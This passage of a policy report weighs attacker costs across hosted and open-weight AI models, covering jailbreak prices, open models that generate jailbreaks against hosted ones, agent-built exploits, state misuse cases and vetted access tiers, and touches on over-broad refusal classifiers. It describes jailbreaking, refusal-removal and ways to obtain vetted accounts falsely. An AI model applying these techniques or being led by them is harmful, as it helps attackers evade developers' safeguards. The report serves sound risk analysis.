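The developer should also publish an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison. If the filtered model remains far less capable than the unfiltered one after the best attack within the budget, filtering has made misuse expensive enough to exclude most novices and many small groups. If a contestant can make the filtered model match the unfiltered one for a few hundred dollars, the developer should judge its next open model by what it can do with the filtered knowledge restored.

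A test of refusals could be simpler. The developer could release a hardened model with no dangerous abilities, offer a similar prize, and watch the sites where people share altered models. Gemma 4's refusals lasted 90 minutes. A model that kept its refusals for six months without losing much of its usefulness would be the first good evidence that this kind of hardening raises an attacker's costs in practice.

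## Whether attackers switch to the cheapest model that will do

Nobody has yet made open weights hard to misuse, so a strong safeguard on a hosted model may only send attackers to an open model that is good enough for the job. The safeguard then denies them only the extra help the hosted model would have given. How much that is depends on the task, how far open models lag behind closed ones, and how much of the work the attacker can do alone.

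### The most a hosted safeguard can add

An attacker will put up with a hosted model's safeguards only while the hosted model is still the cheaper choice. The most that safeguards can add to the attacker's costs is therefore

cost with the open model − cost with the hosted model if it had no safeguards

Suppose a jailbreak for the hosted model costs $2,000, and an attempt succeeds 50% of the time with the hosted model's help and 10% of the time with the open model's. An attempt might cost $10 if a program is testing software for flaws, or $20,000 if it takes weeks of laboratory work. The table gives the average cost of one success.

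| | Attempts at $10 | Attempts at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | $100 | $200,000 |
| Hosted model without safeguards | $20 | $40,000 |
| Hosted model with safeguards | $2,020 | $42,000 |
| Most that safeguards can add | $80 | $160,000 |

When each attempt costs $10, the attacker uses the open model and pays $100, and raising the jailbreak price to $20,000 would not change that choice. When each attempt costs $20,000, the attacker stays with the hosted model until a jailbreak costs more than $160,000. Hosted safeguards are therefore most valuable when failure is expensive, as it probably is in biology, and least valuable for hacking that a program can cheaply retry. If the open model can't do the task at all, no jailbreak price would make the attacker switch to it.

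### Good enough for one attack and useless for another

Whether an open model is good enough for an attacker depends heavily on the task. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, by asking it to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. At that point, safeguards on the closed models were limiting access to a capability that attackers could not get from K3.

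The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so an attacker who could keep retrying might not have needed a closed model. The simulation was easier than a real attack, because K3 started with access to the network, which no one was defending. In a real company, someone might well have noticed the nine failed attempts.

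A skilled hacker can take over when a model gets stuck partway through an attack, but a novice needs a model that can complete it, so the novice has fewer models to choose from and gains more from a good one. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Open models have probably caught up in general ability with the models in that study, all of which date from October 2025 or earlier. They may still give less help in biology, particularly if their developers filtered the training data.

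Open models can also be cheaper to run. The UK AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. It put the cost at $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A similar comparison gave $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker with a task that both models can do would save money by switching to the open one, even if the closed model had no safeguards.

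### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can handle, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests.

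| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4–5 months |
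| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking, simulated networks (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Much of the disagreement about how far open models lag comes from which ability is being measured. They seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with an American official's accusation that Moonshot trained its model on the output of Anthropic's. If that is true, the closed model's safeguards may have limited how much Moonshot's model learned about hacking, since a model that refuses hacking requests gives a copier few good answers to learn from.

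The choice of test matters about as much. Developers can fit a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not to questions they have never seen. An attacker's task is more like a private test, so an index built on public tests may overstate how useful open models are to attackers.

Estimates of the lag also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but that matters little here because attackers can't use those models unless they steal them.

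A lag in months doesn't measure how much more the best closed model can do. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model of the day scored 60. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Hosted safeguards therefore protect a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up, even if the lag stays the same.

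Six to seven months is the most useful of these figures for a release decision about hacking, because it is recent and specific to hacking. Attackers who use only their own hardware may have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an August 2025 analysis found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

Anthropic tried to use the lag in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for hacking, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu's new open model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but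 none worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so one might discount its comparison a little, but Lee and Barry also rank GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

### Open models that attack hosted ones

Attackers who stay with a hosted model can also use open models to write their jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attacking models had only text access to the targets. They used four known methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each.

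Success fell as the gap between the target's MMLU-Pro score and the attacker's grew. The typical relationship was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The formula gives these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
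|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| 90% | 91% | 65% | 31% |

An attacker who switches from a model that scores 60% to one that scores 80% gets about five times as many answers from a target that scores 90%. Models with their safety training intact usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the best model available for attacks is often the best open model. Each strong open release can therefore make existing hosted models easier to attack, even though those models haven't changed. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their deployed models whenever a much stronger open model appears. If open models stay only a few months behind the models they target, they will always be capable enough to be of some use in attacks.

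Safety training can outweigh the gap. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, which fits the UK institute's view that robustness depends mostly on the developer's effort. The formula also describes skilled people poorly. It treats a human as an attacker with a score of 89.8% and predicts that people will become steadily less effective against future models. But people can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, while the tested attacks started afresh each time.

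Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model probably won't stop it from writing jailbreaks. The attacking models' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics, so a model without knowledge of pathogens might still be good at persuading another model to discuss them.

An attacker who uses an open model to write jailbreaks still has to send them to the hosted model, where the developer can flag them. The open model saves an expert time but sends far more messages than a person would, so account bans may be quite effective against this kind of attack.

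### When an agent supplies the skill

Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can also replace experts in the attack itself. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. The model used those fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model did this autonomously in a controlled test, and that Firefox has over 200 million users. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, $1,000 would pay for five hours of an expert's time.

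This result limits how much a head start helps defenders. If they use a closed model to find flaws and then publish the fixes, each fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and an open agent can exploit that flaw on every computer that hasn't been updated. Defenders therefore need to deliver published fixes faster, as well as find flaws sooner.

The simulated network allows another rough price comparison. Twenty hours of expert work would cost $4,000. If a run of Kimi K3 cost $85, as the UK institute estimated for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then at one success in ten runs, each success would cost an average of $850. One success is too few to estimate the rate well, but even at one in forty, the agent would cost less than the expert. It would not replace all of the expert's work, since someone must still get into the network and know what to do with whatever the agent finds there.

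An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 divided the work in a similar way. A group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The agent made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

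Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts it could identify over about ten days, and warned the affected organisations. A state could easily have paid for the hardware to run an open model, so the group presumably chose a closed one because it was better. A group planning the same campaign today could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, and no developer would see the requests.

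### What other documented attackers have used

The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 also relied on ordinary text access. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operators set up a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and audio scripts, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and pitch them to editors.

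Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The bans therefore took away a convenience that another model could provide. Exposure probably hurt the groups more than the bans did. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and these reports revealed campaigns that no one had previously traced to Russia.

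These cases suggest that attackers don't always switch to the cheapest safe option. Open models could edit articles and write social media comments well before October 2026, and an operator who ran one privately would have left OpenAI no records. The operators used ChatGPT anyway, perhaps because it was convenient, familiar or better in the languages they needed. They may also have expected nothing worse than a closed account.

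Other attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI also linked a group whose accounts it had closed the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had stopped. The group either moved to Claude after the ban or had already been using both, so closing its OpenAI accounts did not end its use of hosted models.

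A refusal may have the same limited effect. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The people who asked could have used an open model or written the attacks themselves, and OpenAI might not have found out.

Documented attacks with open models are rarer, and some of them went through a hosting company. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to write commands for the infected computer. The team linked the malware to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, and Google's threat researchers also described it that November. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the group had only text access and depended on a company that could cut it off.

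Criminals also sell chatbots advertised as answering any request. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products with the same name. One used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and the other passed requests to xAI's hosted Grok, with instructions meant to stop it from refusing. Buyers of either product had text access and had to trust the seller, much like the buyers of false accounts described earlier.

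### Why private use rarely appears in the reports

In nearly all of these cases, a company could see the requests, but that doesn't mean most attackers use hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse, while nobody holds such records for a model on a private computer. Suppose 100 groups misuse AI, half through hosted services and half with downloaded weights. If developers discover 30% of the hosted groups and investigators discover 1% of the private ones, the public will hear about 15 hosted cases and, on average, half a private one. Hosted models would then account for about 97% of the reported cases but only 50% of the actual ones.

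Even a developer that catches an attacker sees only part of the operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted a fake expert community, which OpenAI closed in August 2026. OpenAI's models had not produced the content of the group's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI sampled 36 of the articles and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online. OpenAI could find the originals, but it would have had a much harder time establishing where the articles came from if an open model had written them.

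The hosted cases are also a skewed sample of hosted attackers. Careless groups, such as one that drafts reports to its superiors in ChatGPT, are easier to find than groups that split their work between services and reveal little to each. Developers then choose which cases to publish. Threat reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse happens and roughly how it works, but they are weak evidence of how common it is or which kind of access attackers prefer.

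Private use leaves some evidence on the attacker's own machines. Police who seize a criminal group's computers could record which models they find, whether anyone had altered them and what the group had asked them to do. Companies that run open models for customers could also publish threat reports. A few dozen such records would be better evidence of whether attackers switch models than another year of reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

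## Setting release decisions and access tiers by attacker cost

Developers can't stop anyone from downloading another company's open model, but they can decide how much access each customer gets to their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now apply fewer safeguards to customers they have vetted. These access tiers are meant to keep attacks difficult for unvetted users while making the same work easy for defenders. Whether they succeed depends largely on how hard it is for an attacker to get into the vetted tier.

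### Who gets fewer safeguards now

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme for security work. The company has since renamed it Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. An individual must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models. Customers need Red to get the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra.

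Red access would be worth far more to an attacker than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced help, such as linking several exploits together, for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. Blue switches off the separate screening of security requests, which helps with everyday defensive work, but the model itself still refuses the most dangerous requests.

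OpenAI monitors use in both tiers and can suspend a customer at any time. Customers may not resell access or share their credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. Approval doesn't exempt them from data retention. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, needs separate approval, and its API requests must come from approved network addresses.

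Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.2. This model differs in its safeguards from Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the underlying model as the same.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
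| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised testing with the highest-risk techniques | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and keeps its biology safeguards on. By default, it stores requests to Mythos models and their answers for 30 days, and people review what the automated checks flag. Some organisations that are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

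Google has restricted access partly to give defenders a head start. In September, it introduced its Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Vetted defenders in the program got Gemini 4 Argon without its guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). In late October, Google released the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

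The head start lasted about two weeks. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Consumers need a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Google still has a separate version for defenders, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. It plans to give Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to that version, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. Google hosts all these versions, so it can log requests and close accounts even where it has removed the guardrails.

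In biology, the schemes mostly serve institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI still monitors these institutions and blocks help with weapons. For a related tier, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders and a named person who watches for threats from staff. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Request access* sets similar conditions for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for life sciences research. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists who want Mythos 5.2.

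Decisions about release and access also arise for specialised biological models, which may come from university laboratories. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes a way to manage that access.

### How company frameworks and laws treat access

Under their safety frameworks, companies assess what a model can do and then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release. This also applies to models offered only in a restricted tier. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber before giving it to Red customers and rated it High but not Critical for cybersecurity. Wider access can also trigger a new assessment, as fine-tuning access would at Anthropic. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under attack before publishing its weights.

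The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by training computation. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

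The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, deals with access more directly. Signatories agree to choose safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. The code's examples include limiting an API to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. A signatory need not protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. This rule is based on marginal risk, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

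California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so the same duties apply to hosted models and open weights. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover information available only from a rival's chatbot, which makes the baseline stricter than the one in the European code.

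China's draft export controls clearly distinguish between kinds of access, though for different reasons. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies. It would restrict deploying listed models overseas but not foreign use through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The exemption reflects a government's inability to recall published weights, but it also means the controls don't cover models that attackers can already download.

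None of these laws sets a minimum for how much an attack must cost, and legislators would find it hard to set one while tests give such different results. Responsibility for open models is also hard to assign. Casper and colleagues note that these models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, before they reach a user. A law that binds the original developer may not apply to the person who removed the model's refusals.

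### One attacker with $1,000 and a week

The figures from earlier sections allow a rough comparison of the four kinds of access. Suppose the attacker uses methods that others have already developed, pays 2 cents a try, and counts a harmful request as a success if it gets a usable answer.

| | Text access | Token probabilities | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | $58 to $278 | Up to 65 cents | $1.73 | $3 |
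| Next success | Under 3 cents | Up to 65 cents | About 3 cents | 15 cents |
| Chance of discovery | Unknown, but the developer can see every request | As for text | About half of jobs, in one test of auditing | Close to zero through use of the model |
| What the developer can undo | Can patch, close the account or withdraw the model | Can also switch off the probabilities | Can delete the private version | Nothing on existing copies |
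| Basis for the costs | Search for universal jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Single requests, four older models, 2025 | Harmful instructions, GPT-4.1, 2026 | Altered 70-billion-parameter model, assumed rent |

The text figures are the cost of FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks worked on more than 75% of test requests in at least one field, so each further answer takes at most 1.3 tries on average. The fine-tuning figures cover a $1.70 job plus 1.4 tries. For open weights, the attacker downloads a model whose refusals someone else has removed, rents one processor for an hour at $3, and sends 20 requests.

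The costs in the first two rows can't be strictly ranked because they come from different models, years and tasks. Token probabilities look cheapest only because those researchers attacked older models one request at a time. The 65 cents is the cost of the text-only attack on those models, so it would fit equally well in the text column.

The text column would look very different for a well-defended model. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and the roughly $1,200 of expert time that UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5 both exceed this attacker's budget. But an attacker as skilled as AISI's experts would do the work personally and pay almost nothing, so a dollar budget needs an accompanying assumption about skill.

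Catching attackers' accounts does little to protect the fine-tuning service at these prices, since replacing the accounts an auditor catches raises the cost of a job to only about $17. OpenAI's fine-tuning platform is closed to new customers, which is now a larger obstacle than the price.

With open weights, the size of the model matters most. A 70-billion-parameter model runs on one processor, which costs $504 to rent for the whole week, so this attacker's $1,000 is more than enough. A 3-trillion-parameter model costs $72 an hour, so the same $1,000 runs it for just under 14 hours, enough for about 280 requests at $3.60 each.

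The bottom half of the table is more reliable than the top, because what a developer can see and undo doesn't depend on prices.

### What it should cost to enter a tier

A restricted tier gives attackers another way in, because they can pose as defenders. If one false application costs *a* and passes with probability *q*, then

average cost of a false account = a / q

The tier keeps out attackers who compare prices only if this is more than the cheapest other way of getting the same help.

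Suppose it costs an attacker $200 to apply as an individual under a false identity, including the stolen identity and a security key, and one in four such applications succeeds. Each account then costs $800 on average. Posing as a testing firm is much harder. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. If a convincing imitation costs $20,000 and one in five succeeds, each account costs $100,000 on average.

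An attacker who could get a jailbreak for $1,200 would buy the $800 account instead if it gave the same help, but would not pay $100,000 for one. A tier open to individuals should therefore add little to what an attacker can do, and anything more dangerous should be in a tier that is expensive to enter. OpenAI and Anthropic both do roughly this. OpenAI's Blue raised compliance with advanced requests by only half a percentage point, and Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations.

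Stronger general safeguards make false accounts more attractive. If the developer raises the price of a jailbreak from $1,200 to $14,000 but leaves its identity checks alone, an attacker's cheapest route is still a false account, at $800, so the checks have to improve along with the classifiers. Identity checks can also fail without warning. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it found a technical fault in its verification process, and asked the owners to apply again.

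An attacker can also steal a real customer's account or recruit an employee. If 1,000 organisations each give 75 people access, and one user in 10,000 misuses that access or has it stolen each year, there will be seven or eight cases a year. A cap of 25 users per organisation would cut that to two or three. Hardware keys make a stolen password useless on its own, and Anthropic's rule that customers replace API keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works. In the highest tiers, these controls probably matter more than further checks on applicants, because those checks don't screen someone who steals an account.

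### Weighing the harm against the benefit

To choose between kinds of release, a developer can estimate the harm that each would add:

added harm = the sum, over all attacker groups, of N × (p − p₀) × H

N is the number of attackers in the group each year. The chance that one of them succeeds within its budget is *p* under the proposed access and *p₀* with the models and tools that already exist. H is the harm from one success. The developer can read *p* from an effort curve at the group's budget if the curve measures the whole attack and not just getting a harmful answer. The developer then subtracts the added harm from the benefit.

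The following figures are invented. They describe a model that is good at hacking, and the percentages are chances of success in a year.

| Attacker group | Number | Harm per success | Existing tools | Hosted with safeguards | Hosted plus a tier for defenders | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Criminal groups | 100 | $10 million | 5% | 6% | 7% | 15% |
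| State-backed groups | 10 | $100 million | 50% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

With safeguards on the hosted model, the added harm is $1 million from novices, $10 million from criminals and $20 million from states. The next table also includes an assumed benefit for each option.

| Option | Benefit a year | Added harm a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted with safeguards | $200 million | $31 million | $169 million |
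| Hosted plus a tier | $240 million | $61 million | $179 million |
| Open weights | $300 million | $169 million | $131 million |

Open weights have the largest benefit but rank last, mainly because criminal groups gain so much from them. The tier has a narrow advantage, which would disappear if criminal groups succeeded 8% of the time with it instead of 7%. States cause two-thirds of the harm with the tier, and they can afford to set up a convincing fake company, so tighter checks on individuals would hardly change the result.

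The answer also depends on which other models are already public. If another developer had already published an equally good model, *p₀* would rise to the level in the last column, and open weights would add no harm. The benefit would fall too, since users could download the other model. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation when a strong open model appears or someone finds a cheaper attack.

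These numbers are uncertain because attackers don't publish their budgets, and estimates of how many attackers there are may be off by a factor of ten or more. The method can still show which unknowns matter. In this example, the developer should focus on finding out whether criminals can get into the tier, and needn't worry about whether there are 1,000 novices or 2,000. If it records attack effort in computing operations, as Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend, it can recalculate the dollar costs when prices change.

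A harder problem is that the company that profits from a release usually makes the estimates. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, says the company disclosed no outside evaluation in that area, although it gave outsiders a nearly final model to test for other risks. The critique calls for independent checks because so much of Anthropic's evidence was subjective. Every figure in the tables above needs independent checks for the same reason. An outside evaluator should at least be able to see the effort curves and change the assumptions.

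### When a release can't be withdrawn

A release whose average benefit exceeds its average harm can still have a small chance of a very bad result. Suppose a release brings $200 million of benefit a year, with an 80% chance of adding $50 million of harm a year and a 20% chance of adding $600 million. The average harm is $160 million a year, so the release looks worthwhile. The next table compares, over three years, a release that nobody can withdraw with one that the developer ends after six months if the harm turns out to be high.

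| | Harm is low (80%) | Harm is high (20%) | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be withdrawn | +$450 million | −$1,200 million | +$120 million |
| Withdrawn after six months if harm is high | +$450 million | −$200 million | +$320 million |

The ability to withdraw a release is worth $200 million here, even though both releases start with the same benefits and risks. Open weights would need to provide about $67 million a year in extra benefit to make up for losing that ability.

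That value depends on how quickly the developer notices the harm. If it takes two years, the average for the hosted release falls to $200 million and its advantage to $80 million. Withdrawal is incomplete, since attackers keep the answers and working exploits they already have. It also hurts honest customers, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

Competition reduces the value further. If someone else publishes an equally capable model after a year, the first release adds neither harm nor benefit from then on. The average is then $40 million for the irreversible release and $80 million for the reversible one, a difference of $40 million. This case is realistic for most abilities because open models are a few months behind closed ones. Irreversibility matters most when nobody else is likely to publish a similar model soon.

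Hosting a model first and publishing its weights later can combine some of the advantages of both. In the same three-year example, suppose open weights add $100 million a year to the benefit. Publishing at once is then worth $420 million on average, while hosting the model for six months and then publishing only if the harm is low is worth $520 million.

This calculation assumes that six months of hosting shows how harmful the open version would be, which is doubtful. The hosted model is protected by classifiers and account bans, and nobody outside the company can tamper with its weights. Six months with little observed misuse may only mean that these safeguards worked. The developer would still need to attack its own model without the safeguards before treating the hosted period as good evidence.

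### What the checks cost honest users

Access tiers shut out some of the people they are supposed to help. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals can't apply for Red. A new two-person testing firm with no accreditation can't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access until it has been registered for a year. Applicants may not find out why they failed. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days.

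The companies have tried to answer this objection by offering individuals lower access tiers and letting approved firms use the models for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that do this without passing on access. Anthropic's programme also allows it, as long as the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In August, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These measures help organisations that want their software tested, but they do less for independent researchers who want to study advanced exploits, and who will probably turn to an open model.

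General safeguards that are too broad also hurt customers without special access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with a very broad biology classifier and narrowed it over the following weeks, rather than delay the release by weeks or months. That seems reasonable for most users, who got the model sooner, but it made the model less useful to biologists. In the decision method, such losses belong on the benefit side, where a developer can easily overlook them because an unanswered harmless question, unlike a cyberattack, doesn't lead to an incident report.

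Privacy is a particular worry for security teams. Individual applicants must hand over a government identity document and perhaps a live photograph of their face. Their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so if a company stores those requests for 30 days, they become a valuable target for thieves. But without records, a developer would struggle to spot an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests.

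OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on a compromise. *OpenAI Previews ‘Private Safety Processing’ for ZDR Customers* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a system that looks for risks across related requests while OpenAI keeps its promise not to retain their content. Anthropic plans to run automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own infrastructure. Either approach would answer much of the objection for large customers. However, the developer's staff would be less able to read suspicious exchanges, so the developer should test how many attacks the automated checks miss before it offers either approach in its most dangerous tiers.

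The objection about power is harder to answer. A few American companies decide who may use the strongest tools for finding and exploiting software flaws, and the US government takes part in the decision for Anthropic's highest tier. A foreign bank or a critic of that government might reasonably doubt that it would be treated equally. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to admit many more defenders.

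Anthropic has since extended its programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and an individual researcher can now apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2 on an ordinary paid plan. Wider access lets more defenders look for flaws, but it also gives attackers more accounts to imitate or steal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the companies as caught between these two concerns and reports that many defenders complain of high refusal rates.

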